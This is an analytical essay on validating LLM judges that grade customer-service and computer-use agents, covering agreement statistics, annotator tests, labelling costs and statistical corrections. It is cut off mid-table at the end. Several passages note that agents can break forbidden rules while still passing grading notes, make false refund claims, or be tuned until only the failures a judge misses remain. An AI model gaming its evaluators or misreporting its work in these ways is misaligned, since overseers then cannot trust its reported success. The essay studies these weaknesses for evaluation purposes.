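*iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested phone agents on requests that leave details out. In one, a user wants a table at "my usual restaurant for tomorrow". The agent can find the restaurant in the user's history but has to ask for the time and the number of guests. The judge, Claude Sonnet 5, marked about five criteria per task, such as whether the booking was for the right time, and the agent passed a task only if it met all of them. The judge agreed with human labels on 97.0% of tasks (kappa 0.94) and 95.7% of criteria (kappa 0.89).

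*Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (Chong, Abichandani and colleagues, 2026) rewrote the stored answers of τ²-bench and of ToolSandbox, a set of phone-assistant tasks, as "grading notes". Each note describes one subgoal for the agent in ordinary language, such as cancelling a particular reservation. GPT-4.1 judged every note several times, and the majority verdict counted. With GPT-5 as the agent, kappa was 0.84 on the airline tasks and 0.92 on ToolSandbox.

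*PAUSE* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used a simulated health platform where an assistant reads activity records, books appointments and sets reminders. The best judge, Gemini 3 Pro, matched human verdicts on 87.2% of easy and 85.1% of hard trajectories. GPT-5-mini matched them on 80.2% and 77.1%.

*MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that act on pictures a user sends, such as a photo of an event poster. Three experts labelled the same 100 trajectories without seeing the judge's verdicts. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the main judge, agreed with their majority label on 86% of them (kappa 0.709).

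| Study | Labelled sample | Human raters | What the judge held | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ning and colleagues | 100 trajectories | Two, each with a different 50 | Rubric, hidden user profile, the missing details, screenshots | Kappa 0.94 |
| Chong and colleagues | 27 to 42 subgoals per agent and benchmark | Number not given | Grading notes, full trajectory | Kappa 0.60 to 0.94 |
| Chen and colleagues | Size not given | Number not given | Stored targets, summary of a reference run | 77% to 87% |
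| Ma and colleagues | 100 trajectories | Three, all with the same 100 | Completion criteria, database changes, images | Kappa 0.709 |

The study with the lowest headline kappa has the best design. Ning and colleagues had only one person label each trajectory, so their study can't show how much people agree on these tasks. Chong and colleagues let their raters answer "ambiguous" and counted every such answer as agreement with the judge. The range of 0.84 to 0.92 also applies only to the GPT-5 agent, and the same judge scored as low as 0.60 with other agents.

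The raw percentages in *PAUSE* are hard to interpret without knowing how many trajectories passed. GPT-5 completed 95% of the easy tasks by the benchmark's own scoring. On a sample of similar trajectories, a judge that passed every one would beat all four judges that Chen and colleagues tested.

### Why similar judges do much worse elsewhere

A stronger judge model can't be the whole explanation. In Chong and colleagues' study, GPT-4.1 reached kappas of 0.71 to 0.93 on the airline tasks, depending on the agent. But in Im's study, which used conversations from the same benchmark, the same model barely beat a rule that passes everything.

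One difference is that the prompts in the high-agreement studies gave the judge the stored subgoals, the user's hidden preferences or a list of what had changed in the database, whereas Im's judges had the customer's script and had to work out the right outcome themselves. Researchers have partly tested this explanation. GPT-4 accepted far fewer wrong maths answers when Zheng and colleagues gave it a reference solution. The evidence for agents is weaker, because Advani's best judge improved only slightly when given the full task specification, and the gain could be due to chance. Judges may also fail to use the reference they are given. Chen and colleagues noticed that GPT-5-mini, their weakest judge, tended to assess the trajectory on its own instead of comparing it with the reference summary.

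Small yes-or-no questions probably help as well. In Mohammadi's refund experiment, the judge was clearly better at detecting planted faults when told to check every step and not just the reply. The experiment tested the effect of this instruction directly, but only on planted faults. The high-agreement studies didn't compare their criteria with a single overall verdict on the same trajectories, so we don't know how much the criteria contributed to the agreement.

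Criteria can also raise agreement by leaving things out. ToolSandbox defines "milestones", events that must happen, and "minefields", events that must not. Chong and colleagues converted only the milestones into grading notes. An agent could therefore do something forbidden and still satisfy every note, and the judge and the human rater would agree that it had met all its subgoals.

The effect of the balance between passes and fails on kappa can be calculated without an experiment. The raters in *MM-ToolSandBox* passed 44 of the 100 trajectories, close to an even split. The judge failed 12 of those 44 and passed 2 of the other 56. If it made errors at the same rates on a set where 90% of conversations were successful, it would agree with people on 75% of them, and its kappa would fall from 0.71 to 0.33. The iPrefBench sample must also have been fairly even, because 97.0% agreement gives a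 kappa of 0.94 only if chance agreement is about 50%.

Ma and colleagues gave their raters the same instructions, completion criteria and database changes that the judge received. This is a sensible way to test whether a judge applies a rubric correctly, but it can't show that the rubric is right. Raters who used their own idea of success might well agree with the judge less. The raters were also specialists in building tool-calling agents, who may read a rubric much as the people who wrote it do. Both effects are plausible but are conjecture, because none of the four studies had a second group label the same trajectories without the rubric.

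### "As well as people agree with each other"

Agreeing with people as well as they agree with each other is an easy standard for a judge to meet when people disagree a lot, as they did about the simulated hotel and restaurant customers with strong personalities. Developers often use this comparison to defend a judge.

A judge can clear the bar while making the same serious mistake every time. Suppose an airline has 100 conversations, 10 of which contain an improper cancellation. Human raters are careless but unbiased, and each gives the wrong label to a random 15% of conversations. Two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong:

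0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 74.5%

The judge is right about the other 90 conversations but passes all 10 improper cancellations. It agrees with a rater on 85% of the 90 and 15% of the 10, or 78% overall, which is more often than raters agree with each other. Yet a single careless rater would catch 8 or 9 of the 10 improper cancellations, and a majority of three would catch 94% on average.

The problem is worse if the raters make the same mistake as the judge. If the guideline omitted the insurance condition and every rater also passed the 10 cancellations, agreement between raters would rise to 77% and agreement with the judge to 86.5%, because everyone would be wrong about the same conversations.

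The judge-human and human-human agreement figures also need to measure the same thing. Ma and colleagues compare the judge's kappa of 0.709 with a kappa of 0.782 among the raters, but the first measures agreement with the majority label and the second measures agreement between individual raters. On average, two raters agreed on 89.3% of the trajectories, so the three raters must have split two to one on 16 of the 100. The judge disagreed with the majority on 14. If all 14 were among the split trajectories, the judge agreed with the average rater about 90% of the time, about as often as another rater would. If none were, the figure is about 81%, and all the judge's mistakes were on trajectories where the three raters agreed.

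### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposed a fairer comparison with a yes-or-no result. At least three people and the judge label the same random sample of 50 to 100 items. The researchers then set one person aside and check whether that person's labels or the judge's are closer to those of the remaining people.

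For each conversation, they calculate the share of the remaining raters whose label the judge matched, and the same share for A. From these they get two proportions:

ρ(judge) = share of conversations where the judge did at least as well as A

ρ(A) = share of conversations where A did at least as well as the judge

Ties count towards both ρ(judge) and ρ(A). Suppose A and the judge tie on 80 of 100 conversations, the judge is closer to the other raters on 8, and A is closer on 12. Then ρ(judge) is 0.88 and ρ(A) is 0.92.

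A is slightly better but also costs much more. Calderon and colleagues therefore subtract an allowance, ε, from A's proportion. The judge wins against A if a one-sided paired t-test shows that ρ(judge) is greater than ρ(A) − ε. In the example, the judge trails by 0.04, with a standard error of about 0.045. If ε is 0.10, then

t = (0.04 − 0.10) / 0.045 ≈ −1.3

and the p-value is about 0.09, which is not a win at the usual threshold of 0.05. If ε is 0.15, t is about −2.5, the p-value is about 0.008, and the judge wins. The same labels give opposite answers, so researchers should choose ε before they see any results.

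Calderon and colleagues repeat the comparison with each of the other raters set aside in turn. Running several tests raises the chance of a lucky win, so they use the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure to keep the expected share of false wins to 5%. The judge may replace human raters if it wins against at least half of them, which means two out of three on the smallest panel. They suggest a stricter threshold where mistakes are serious. They tested six models on ten datasets, and on nine of these at least one model passed with at least one prompt.

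The test depends heavily on the panel. Calderon and colleagues assume that nobody has the true labels, so they use the remaining raters' labels instead. If the raters all misread a clause, a judge that misreads it too will do well, and a judge that reads it correctly will lose. The raters also have to be the kind of people the judge would replace, because beating three crowd workers is no evidence that a judge could replace the airline's policy experts.

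The test also doesn't give extra weight to serious mistakes. The judge that approved all 10 improper cancellations would normally pass the test, even with accurate labels from most raters. Compared with each careless rater, the judge would be closer to the other two raters on about 10 conversations and further from them on about 6, which is comfortably enough to win the comparison with an ε of 0.10.

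All the raters must also label all the items, which crowd workers often don't. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) removed this requirement in *AltRA-Test*. They repeatedly draw a random sample of items and a few human labels for each, replace one label per item with the judge's, and compare Krippendorff's alpha before and after. The judge passes if alpha falls by no more than a set allowance in at least 95% of the draws. By default, the allowance is a tenth of the human disagreement, so it is larger where people agree less. It is 0.04 if the raters' alpha is 0.60, and 0.07 if their alpha is 0.30. Omar and colleagues advise against using the test where human agreement is below 0.2, because the raters then share hardly any opinion for a judge to preserve.

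They ran it on 18 models and 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations (35%), or in 95 (47%) when each used the best of five prompts. The second figure is probably slightly too high, since choosing a prompt by its results favours lucky ones. Whether a model passed depended mainly on the dataset, so a pass on somebody else's task is weak evidence that a model would pass on an airline's.

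Of the high-agreement studies, *MM-ToolSandBox* has the right data for either test, because three raters labeled the same 100 trajectories. Ning and colleagues would need more labels, since each of their trajectories has only one.

### Four uses of a judge

"Replacing human raters" can mean choosing the better of two agents, estimating how often an agent succeeds, deciding whether to accept one particular conversation, or finding rare and serious failures. Different judge errors matter for each use. Ma and colleagues compared four judges against the same human labels, and the best judge depended on the use.

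| Judge | Kappa | Pass rate (people: 44%) | False passes (of 56 failures) | False fails (of 44 successes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.709 | 34% | 2 | 12 |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 0.741 | 51% | 10 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 0.677 | 46% | 9 | 7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.578 | 28% | 2 | 18 |

Ranking agents requires the least accuracy from a judge. A judge with the same error rates on two agents will usually rank them correctly, given enough conversations, even if its estimates of their success rates are both wrong. When Ma and colleagues rescored ten agents with the Claude, Qwen and Gemini judges, the rankings were nearly identical (rank correlations of 0.95 to 0.99), although one agent's success rate was 34.9% with the Claude judge and 47.3% with the Qwen judge.

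Those ten agents ranged from very weak to strong, which makes a high correlation easy to reach. The ranking of agents with similar scores is less certain. The Claude judge put GPT-5.4 6.6 points ahead of Qwen 3.5-27B, while the Qwen judge put them level. Compared with the Gemini judge, the Qwen judge scored agents from the Qwen family 6.8 points higher and other agents only 1.3 points higher. These comparisons also measure only how well the judges agree with one another. The study has 20 human-labelled trajectories for each of five agents, which is too few to check the ranking against human ratings.

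A judge can reverse a ranking if its error rate differs between agents. Suppose agent A succeeds in 50% of conversations and agent B in 45%, but B describes its failures more confidently. If the judge passes every success, along with 10% of A's failures and 25% of B's, it scores A at 55% and B at about 59%.

A judge can estimate a success rate accurately only if its false passes and false fails roughly cancel out. Gemini's estimate of 46% was the closest to the human figure, even though two other judges had a higher kappa, because its 9 false passes and 7 false fails nearly cancelled out. Whether the errors cancel depends on how often the agent succeeds. With the same error rates, Gemini's estimate would be about 77% for an agent that succeeds 90% of the time. The Claude judge's estimate was 10 points too low even on the sample itself, so Ma and colleagues treat their published success rates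 as a lower bound. A small set of human labels can correct an estimated success rate, but not the verdict on an individual conversation.

An airline that wants to close a case without human review needs the judge's passes to be right. Of the 34 trajectories that the Claude judge passed, 32 had succeeded (94%). Of the 51 that Qwen passed, 41 had succeeded (80%), even though Qwen had the higher kappa. The Claude judge is therefore the better choice for accepting single conversations but a poor one for estimating a success rate, while the opposite is true of Gemini. Because the Claude judge did not pass 12 of the 44 successes, people would have to review those as well as nearly all the failures.

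A judge is hardest to validate when its job is to find rare failures. Ma and colleagues had a second judge check whether the simulated user had behaved plausibly, and one person labelled the same 100 trajectories. The person found 10 implausible users. The judge flagged 4 of these, along with 17 that the person had accepted, for a raw agreement of 77% and a kappa of 0.142. A judge that passed every user would have reached 90% agreement. Ma and colleagues still consider the simulator reliable because failures were few, and removing the flagged conversations left the ranking of the agents essentially unchanged. That is reasonable for ranking agents, but a company could not rely on a judge that misses 6 in 10 failures to find its worst conversations.

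Overall agreement is almost useless for measuring how well a judge catches such failures, because a random sample contains so few. To show with 95% confidence that a judge misses fewer than 5% of forbidden writes, an airline would have to test it on 59 known examples, and the judge would have to catch all of them (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05). If forbidden writes occur in 1% of conversations, experts would have to read about 5,900 conversations to find that many. The airline could instead plant violations or search for suspicious cases, but planted violations tend to be more obvious than real ones, and a search finds only the kinds of failure somebody thought to look for.

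### When a validation expires

A validation applies only to the judge, prompt, agents and policy that were tested. In Chong and colleagues' results, the same judge with the same instructions had a kappa of 0.94 on ToolSandbox for a GPT-4o-mini agent but 0.60 for a GPT-4.1 agent. On the airline tasks, the figures were 0.93 and 0.71. Each figure comes from only about 30 to 40 subgoals, so some of the difference is probably chance. Better agents also fail less often, which lowers kappa even if the judge's error rates stay the same. In addition, GPT-4.1 was itself the judge and may have overlooked the kinds of mistakes it makes. Whatever the cause, a company that had tested the judge only on GPT-4o-mini would have overestimated its agreement with human raters on GPT-4.1.

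Which checks a company has to repeat depends on what changed. After changing the judge or its prompt, it can run the new version on conversations that people have already labelled, which takes no extra human time. It should do this even when the model's name stays the same, since an update to the serving software alone changed many verdicts in Mohammadi's study. It should also avoid using some of the labelled conversations when developing the prompt, because otherwise the new version may just have been tuned to the existing labels.

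A new agent requires new human labels, because the old conversations don't contain its mistakes. New labels matter most when developers have used the judge's scores to improve the agent, since they may have removed the failures the judge detects and kept, or even encouraged, the ones it misses.

A new policy can make the labels wrong. If the airline extended its 24-hour cancellation window to 48 hours, some cancellations that experts had marked as wrong would become correct. The experts would have to relabel the conversations affected by the change, and the airline would have to update the judge's prompt and any stored criteria. Otherwise the judge would still agree closely with the labels, but both would reflect the old policy.

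Changes in what customers ask for are easier to miss. A storm may bring hundreds of complicated rebookings, and the judge may make different errors on these than on simple refunds. So besides kappa, a company should track false passes and false fails separately for each common type of request.

*Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to repeat checks of a judge with fewer human labels. Several other language models score all the items, and the method measures how well the judge agrees with those models. It then draws 20 random subsets and chooses the one where this agreement is closest to its value on the full set. People label only that subset. Across 15 datasets, the method's estimates of the judge's agreement with people had 18.7% less error on average than estimates from a random subset, and it needed about a third fewer labels for the same accuracy. It beat random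 selection in about 65% of comparisons when used to decide whether a judge was above a required threshold.

Unell and colleagues tested this on scores for written texts such as stories and summaries, not on agent conversations. The method works only if a subset that is representative of agreement among the models is also representative of agreement between the judge and people. If all the models score an agent's refund claims as true, their scores can't be used to send human raters the conversations where those claims are false.

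## What human evaluation and LLM judging cost

A company that rechecks its judge after every new agent or policy has to pay people to label conversations each time. The bill for human labels is

Human cost = preparation + conversations × raters × hours per conversation × hourly wage + settling disputes

Preparation covers writing the guideline, training the raters and assembling the material they will read. That material may also need fixing. Before labelling began, Im found that the annotators' packets cut off long tool results and had to regenerate every packet.

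Suppose an airline wants labels for 200 conversations. Writing the guideline and training three raters takes 32 hours. Each rater spends 20 minutes on each conversation, for a total of 200 hours. The three disagree about 50 conversations and meet for 10 minutes over each, which adds 25 hours of rater time. At $20 an hour, the full 257 hours cost $5,140, or $25.70 per final label. A quote based only on one rater's reading time would be $6.67 per label, about a quarter of the full cost.

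### How long raters take

The 20-minute figure comes from Pisupati and colleagues, whose annotators spent about that long on a τ-bench conversation and 30 minutes on a coding task. They only checked steps that a judge had already flagged, and looking for every error would take longer. The experts who audited four benchmarks answered a simpler question, whether the agent had done what the user asked, and needed about 11 minutes per trajectory.

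Voice conversations take longer to rate. The raters in the study by Singh and colleagues rated 10 to 15 in a six-hour day, or one every 24 to 36 minutes. They compared each spoken conversation with a typed version and an ideal one, marked speech-recognition errors and counted the turns the agent needed to recover from each error. Three people rated each of the 242 conversations, which took roughly 360 hours in total, not counting the time of the senior annotator who handled disputes.

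Three studies of other kinds of agent show that rating takes longer when raters have to locate errors. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, had three experts find the step that caused each of 184 failures by teams of agents. Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *TRAIL*, had annotators mark every error in 148 records of agents researching questions or fixing software. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *OSWorld-Pro*, collected labels for every step of 305 long computer tasks, such as building a spreadsheet and then a presentation from it.

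The table applies the same wage, $20 an hour, to all of them. That figure is an assumption from *MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026), which compared the labelling costs of several datasets.

| Task | Combined minutes per record | Cost at $20 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Check the errors a judge flagged in a τ-bench conversation (Pisupati and colleagues) | 20 | $6.67 |
| Find the step that caused a failure (Zhang and colleagues) | 27.5 | $9.16 |
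| Score a voice conversation, three raters (Singh and colleagues) | 72 to 108 | $24 to $36 |
| Mark every error, then check the labels four times (Deshpande and colleagues) | 110 to 120 | $37 to $40 |
| Label every step of a long computer task (Wang and colleagues) | over 980 | over $320 |

*MAADBench* wrongly describes the 27.5 minutes as the time per annotator. In the original paper, the three experts spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours, for a total of 84.3 hours, or 27.5 minutes of combined time per failure. The dollar estimate in *MAADBench* is right because it uses the total. The time is fairly short because the experts divided the failures among themselves. They then discussed the labels they were unsure of, which made up 15% to 30% of each expert's labels, and checked one another's work.

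Checking can take longer than labelling. In *TRAIL*, the first annotator needed 30 to 40 minutes per record, and each of four rounds of checks added 20 minutes. In a sample of 63 records, reviewers changed about 62 of 1,141 steps. If all of those records went through the four rounds, checking took about 81 minutes, or $27, per changed step. That much checking is easier to justify for a dataset that other researchers will rely on for years than for an airline's monthly report.

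For *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang and colleagues first tried to save effort on checking by having reviewers only comment on the annotators' labels. But an annotator spent 5 to 20 hours on a task, and reviewers who had not done the same work could point out individual mistakes but not check the labels as a whole. The team therefore had each reviewer label the task independently before seeing the annotator's labels. If the two sets of labels differed on more than 5% of steps, the task went back for rework.

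When raters also play the customer, as in the study by Seshadri and colleagues, they have to hold the conversation before they can rate it. They can't skim it, and they have to wait for the agent's replies.

### What an hour costs

Annotators' hourly wages vary at least as much as the time they take. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026), crowd workers on Prolific earned £9 an hour, about $12, for deciding whether German TikTok comments were hostile to immigrants. Prolific's fee added a third to the wage bill. Most of the 25 people who labelled *OSWorld-Pro* worked in India and Nigeria, so an estimate of $20 an hour may be too high for them. That estimate is surely too low for the annotators in the study by Pisupati and colleagues, who each had more than 10 years of data science experience.

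An airline checking whether a cancellation followed its policy needs someone who knows the policy. If that person costs $60 an hour, including overheads, a 20-minute reading costs $20, compared with $6.67 for a crowd worker. Hiring three crowd workers for the same $20 would help with careless mistakes, but not with a clause that none of them understands.

Savings reported for short texts, such as the comments in the TikTok study, are a poor guide to savings for agent conversations. The typical comment had 14 words, and Hakimi and colleagues got 8,150 judgements from 26 hours of paid work, or one every 11 seconds. Several people labelled some of the comments, so human labelling cost 8.3 cents per comment, compared with 0.1 cents for GPT-5.2. At $6.67, having a person read one agent conversation costs as much as labelling 80 comments. Although a research team can often afford human labels for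 all its short texts, few companies could afford them for all their agents' conversations.

### The bill for a judge

The matching formula for an LLM judge is

Judge cost = prompt and rubric design + validation labels + conversations × calls × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

The last term can be very small. Im paid $5.10, or $0.0024 per conversation, to have GPT-4.1-mini judge 2,160 conversations with the airline's or shop's policy in its prompt, calling it twice for each. The $6.67 it costs to have one person read one conversation would cover about 2,800 conversations with this judge. Generating the conversations and running the judge without the policy cost much more, at least $88.

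Stronger judges and longer records cost more. Im also had three models judge 120 conversations from full transcripts, again calling each model twice per verdict. *OSWorld-Pro* reports costs for much longer records, which average 55 steps with a screenshot for each. Its judges were the three versions of GPT-5.6, which from most to least expensive are Sol, Terra and Luna. The table shows their cost at the highest reasoning setting, with one call per record.

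| Judge | Record | Cost per record |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | Customer-service conversation | $0.003 |
| GPT-4.1 | Customer-service conversation | $0.013 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Customer-service conversation | $0.029 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Long computer task | $0.05 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Long computer task | $0.51 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Long computer task | $0.82 |

The last figure can be worked out from the number of tokens. An average record took 144,566 input tokens and 12,004 output tokens. The totals that Wang and colleagues report imply list prices of $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens for Sol, so one record costs

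144,566 × $0.000004 + 12,004 × $0.00002 ≈ $0.58 + $0.24 = $0.82

Calling the judge three times and taking a majority vote would raise this to $2.45, or somewhat less with the discount providers give for repeated input. The human labels for the same record cost over $320 at $20 an hour. Even for a very long record, a strong judge is about 400 times cheaper than people with one call, and more than 100 times cheaper with three.

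Reading is usually the most expensive part of judging a long record. Input accounted for about 70% of Sol's cost at the highest reasoning setting and over 90% with reasoning turned off. Going from no reasoning to the highest setting therefore increased the cost by only 32%, while Sol's agreement with the human labels rose from 83.8% to 94.1% of subgoals. A cheap model with a lot of reasoning can also agree with the human labels more often than an expensive one with little. Luna at its highest setting matched them on 91.2% of subgoals and cost $15.45 for all 305 tasks, while Sol at its low setting matched them on 89.1% and cost $192.88.

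The cost of judging depends as much on the judge's design as on the model's price. The first version for *OSWorld-Pro* made a separate call for every subgoal at every step. With 55 steps and about nine subgoals, that is roughly 500 calls per task, before any follow-up questions. The final version puts the whole record into one call, which made the judging affordable. However, some requests reached 500 megabytes and only OpenAI's models accepted them, so the team could not use another company's model to check for bias towards OpenAI's agents.

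Some LLM judges have cost more. *MAADBench* cites an average of $1.80 per record for the judge, built on OpenAI's o1, that labelled failures by teams of agents for the MAST dataset. The average ranged from $0.37 to $4.14 depending on which software ran the agents.

### Validation labels dominate

For most companies, the largest cost of using an LLM judge will be paying people to check it. Suppose the airline has three raters label 100 conversations, spending 20 minutes on each. At $20 an hour, this costs $2,000, excluding the cost of resolving disputes. Having GPT-5.6 Sol judge 10,000 conversations, at the price Im paid, costs another $290. The total is $2,290, or 23 cents per conversation. If the airline has 1,000 conversations to judge, the total is $2,029, or about $2 per conversation. Below about 300 conversations, paying one person to read them all would be cheaper.

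This comparison leaves out the cost of writing the guideline, because the airline needs one in either case. Hakimi and colleagues gave the language model their guideline for human evaluators word for word, so they exclude design costs from both sides. A judge for agent conversations may need more work, since somebody has to decide how to present the tool results and test whether the judge reads them correctly.

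Validating a judge costs much more when the failures are rare. In the earlier example, people had to read about 5,900 conversations to find the 59 forbidden writes needed to test a judge. That would cost about $39,000 at $20 an hour and $118,000 at $60. GPT-5.6 Sol could judge the same conversations for about $170. An airline that skips the human reading saves most of the money, but it does not know whether the judge catches the failures the airline cares about most.

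### Falling prices and fixed reading time

Output of the same quality usually costs less with newer models. If judging of the same quality became ten times cheaper in a year, for example, the 82-cent verdict would cost about 8 cents.

The cost of human evaluation isn't falling the way token prices are. A rater has to read the conversation, look up the policy and compare the two, and raters won't read any faster next year. Wages generally rise. Records are also getting longer as agents take on bigger tasks, so the human cost per record may well go up. Longer records also cost more to evaluate with an LLM judge, but falling token prices can offset this.

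Lower token prices may still not reduce what a company spends on LLM judging. It can put the savings toward accuracy by moving to the strongest available judge, making more calls or using longer prompts. In Im's study, a verdict from GPT-5.6 Sol cost about 11 times as much as one from GPT-4.1-mini. The validation labels are human work, so they cost as much as before. As token prices approach zero, checking the automatic verdicts would account for nearly all of their cost.

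Software can save some of the raters' time. In *Annotrace* (2026), a workbench for labelling agent records step by step, a language model proposes questions and drafts answers, and a person answers the same questions. Correcting a draft is probably quicker than starting from nothing. But accepting a plausible draft without checking it is no more useful than copying a chatbot's answers. Wang and colleagues banned their annotators from using language models and looked for repetitive labels and suspicious working times.

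### When the cheap verdict becomes the expensive one

Dividing the price of a verdict by its accuracy makes the judge look unbeatable. The quarter-cent judge agreed with the human labels on the task question in 62.2% of conversations, so it cost about 0.4 cents per correct verdict. No human rater can come close to that. But this calculation treats a wrong verdict as free. A more useful one adds the expected loss from false passes:

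Cost per conversation = cost of checking + share that fail × share of failures missed × loss per missed failure

The loss here is what the company could have saved by catching the failure. If the airline can't recover an improper refund, catching it doesn't save that money, but it may still save a great deal by letting developers fix the agent before it repeats the mistake hundreds of times.

Suppose 5% of the airline's conversations fail. A human reviewer costs $6.67 per conversation, catches 90% of the failures and never marks a good conversation as failed. If the airline uses a judge, the reviewer reads only the conversations that the judge marks as failed. The table compares four ways of checking, using the prices and error rates that Im found for GPT-4.1-mini with the policy and GPT-5.6 Sol without it. Each amount is the total cost per conversation, including the cost of missed failures.

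| Method | Loss of $20 per missed failure | Loss of $100 | Loss of $500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checking | $1.00 | $5.00 | $25.00 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, then a person | $0.93 | $4.48 | $22.23 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, then a person | $2.11 | $3.60 | $11.06 |
| A person reads everything | $6.77 | $7.17 | $9.17 |

The small judge costs almost nothing to run, but it misses so many failures that it is barely better than no checking. When each missed failure costs $500, the small judge is the most expensive of the three ways of checking, at more than twice the cost of having a person read everything.

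GPT-5.6 Sol has the opposite problem. It marks about a quarter of all conversations as failures, and most of those are good. Reviewing them adds $1.70 per conversation judged, compared with three cents for the verdict itself. This judge is the cheapest method when a missed failure costs between about $66 and $360. Above that, it is cheapest to have a person read every conversation.

These thresholds depend heavily on the assumptions. If only 1% of conversations fail, having a person read everything is the cheapest option only when a missed failure costs more than about $1,850, because the reviewer finds nothing in most conversations. Paying the reviewer $60 an hour roughly triples both thresholds. If the reviewer catches only 70% of failures, which is plausible for policy questions where people often disagree, the $360 threshold rises to about $465. The judges' error rates are also uncertain.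 They come from 120 labelled conversations, weighted to represent a set in which 43% had failed, and could differ for an agent that rarely fails.

During development, no real customer loses money because the test customers are simulated, but the company may release the worse of two agents. If that agent failed in one more conversation per 100 and each failure cost $50, the loss over the next 100,000 conversations would be $50,000. Having one person read 500 test conversations costs about $3,300, so it pays for itself if it lowers the chance of choosing the worse agent by at least 7 percentage points.

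## Using a few human labels to correct many LLM verdicts

Suppose an airline has 10,000 conversations between its agent and customers, and can pay people to read only 100. If about half of the 100 succeeded, the agent's true success rate could be about 10 percentage points higher or lower, which is too imprecise for most decisions. An LLM judge can assess all 10,000, but judging more conversations doesn't remove its bias. The airline can use the 100 human labels to estimate this bias and correct the judge's overall pass rate, although this doesn't correct individual verdicts.

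### Solving for the true success rate

One way to do this uses two properties of the judge. Sensitivity is the share of successful conversations that it passes, and specificity is the share of failed ones that it fails. The judge's pass rate is made up of correct passes and false passes:

observed pass rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

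true rate = (observed pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges and derives confidence intervals for the corrected estimate.

The correction works badly with a very lenient judge, such as GPT-4.1-mini in Im's study. People passed 56.8% of the conversations on the task question, and the judge, working without the policy, passed 94.9%. Its false passes and false fails imply a sensitivity of 0.9683 and a specificity of 0.0764, so the corrected rate is

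(0.949 + 0.0764 − 1) / (0.9683 + 0.0764 − 1) = 0.0254 / 0.0447 ≈ 0.57

The estimate matches the human figure only because the sensitivity and specificity came from the same labels. On new conversations, it would be almost useless because the divisor is only 0.0447. The judge would pass 92.4% of conversations if the agent failed every task and 96.8% if it completed every task, and the divisor is the difference between these two rates before rounding. An error of one percentage point in the observed pass rate therefore becomes an error of about 22 points in the corrected success rate.

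Judging more conversations makes the observed pass rate more precise, but the estimate of the judge's specificity still depends on the human labels. Im's study has 120 human-labeled conversations, 52 of which are failures on the task question. If all 52 counted equally, the corrected estimate would be about 70% if the judge had identified one more failure and about 24% if it had identified one fewer.

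GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy has a sensitivity of about 0.77 and a specificity of about 0.70, also estimated from the 120 labels. The divisor is 0.46, so an error of one point becomes an error of about two. Sol's raw pass rate was 56.7%, nearly the same as the human rate, because its false passes and false fails cancelled out.

The correction works well when the judge is accurate and both kinds of label are plentiful. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether two comments on a scientific paper made the same point, and applied the correction to its verdicts on 65,704 pairs. GPT-5.4 was right about 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, which gives a divisor of 0.84.

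Correcting a judge's verdicts with too few human labels can produce impossible rates. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a judge checked whether the products and films that language models recommended were in a catalogue. The judge's specificity for the film catalogue was estimated from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. The researchers kept the raw rates as their main result.

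### Adding the average difference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) avoids the division. In its simplest form,

estimate = judge's pass rate on all conversations + average of (human label − judge's verdict) on the labelled ones

Suppose the judge passes 57% of the airline's 10,000 conversations. People also read 100 of these and pass 55, while the judge passes 60 of the same 100. The judge's pass rate is 5 percentage points too high on this sample, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 is 57% − 5% = 52%.

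If the labelled conversations are a random sample, this estimate is right on average even when the judge is terrible. But a terrible judge can make it less precise than the human labels alone. A refined version, PPI++, therefore gives the judge a weight, w:

estimate = human pass rate on the sample + w × (judge's pass rate on everything − judge's pass rate on the sample)

Setting w = 1 gives the simple version, and setting w = 0 uses only the human labels. In the example, a weight of 0.46 gives 55% + 0.46 × (57% − 60%) ≈ 53.6%. The judge passed a slightly higher share of conversations in the sample than overall, which suggests the sample was a little easier than average, so the estimate comes down.

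The best weight follows from the variance. Write h for the human label and j for the judge's verdict, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. If the judge has assessed a very large number of conversations, its overall pass rate is practically a known constant. The only uncertainty left comes from averaging h − w × j over the n labelled conversations, so

variance = [Var(h) − 2w × Cov(h, j) + w² × Var(j)] / n

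This is smallest when w = Cov(h, j) / Var(j). Substituting that weight gives

variance = Var(h) × (1 − r²) / n

where r is the correlation between the human labels and the judge's verdicts. Human labels alone have a variance of Var(h) / n, so the judge reduces it by a fraction r². The airline can reach the same precision with that fraction fewer labels.

In Im's weighted data, r is about 0.10 for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.46 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Squaring r gives the reduction in human labels needed, about 1% and 22%. An airline that would otherwise need 100 human labels would need 99 with GPT-4.1-mini and 78 with Sol.

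The table shows the 95% margin of error, in percentage points, for 100 randomly chosen human labels and an unlimited number of LLM verdicts. The margins are based on the normal approximation and assume that Im's error rates are exact.

| Method | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±9.7 | ±9.7 |
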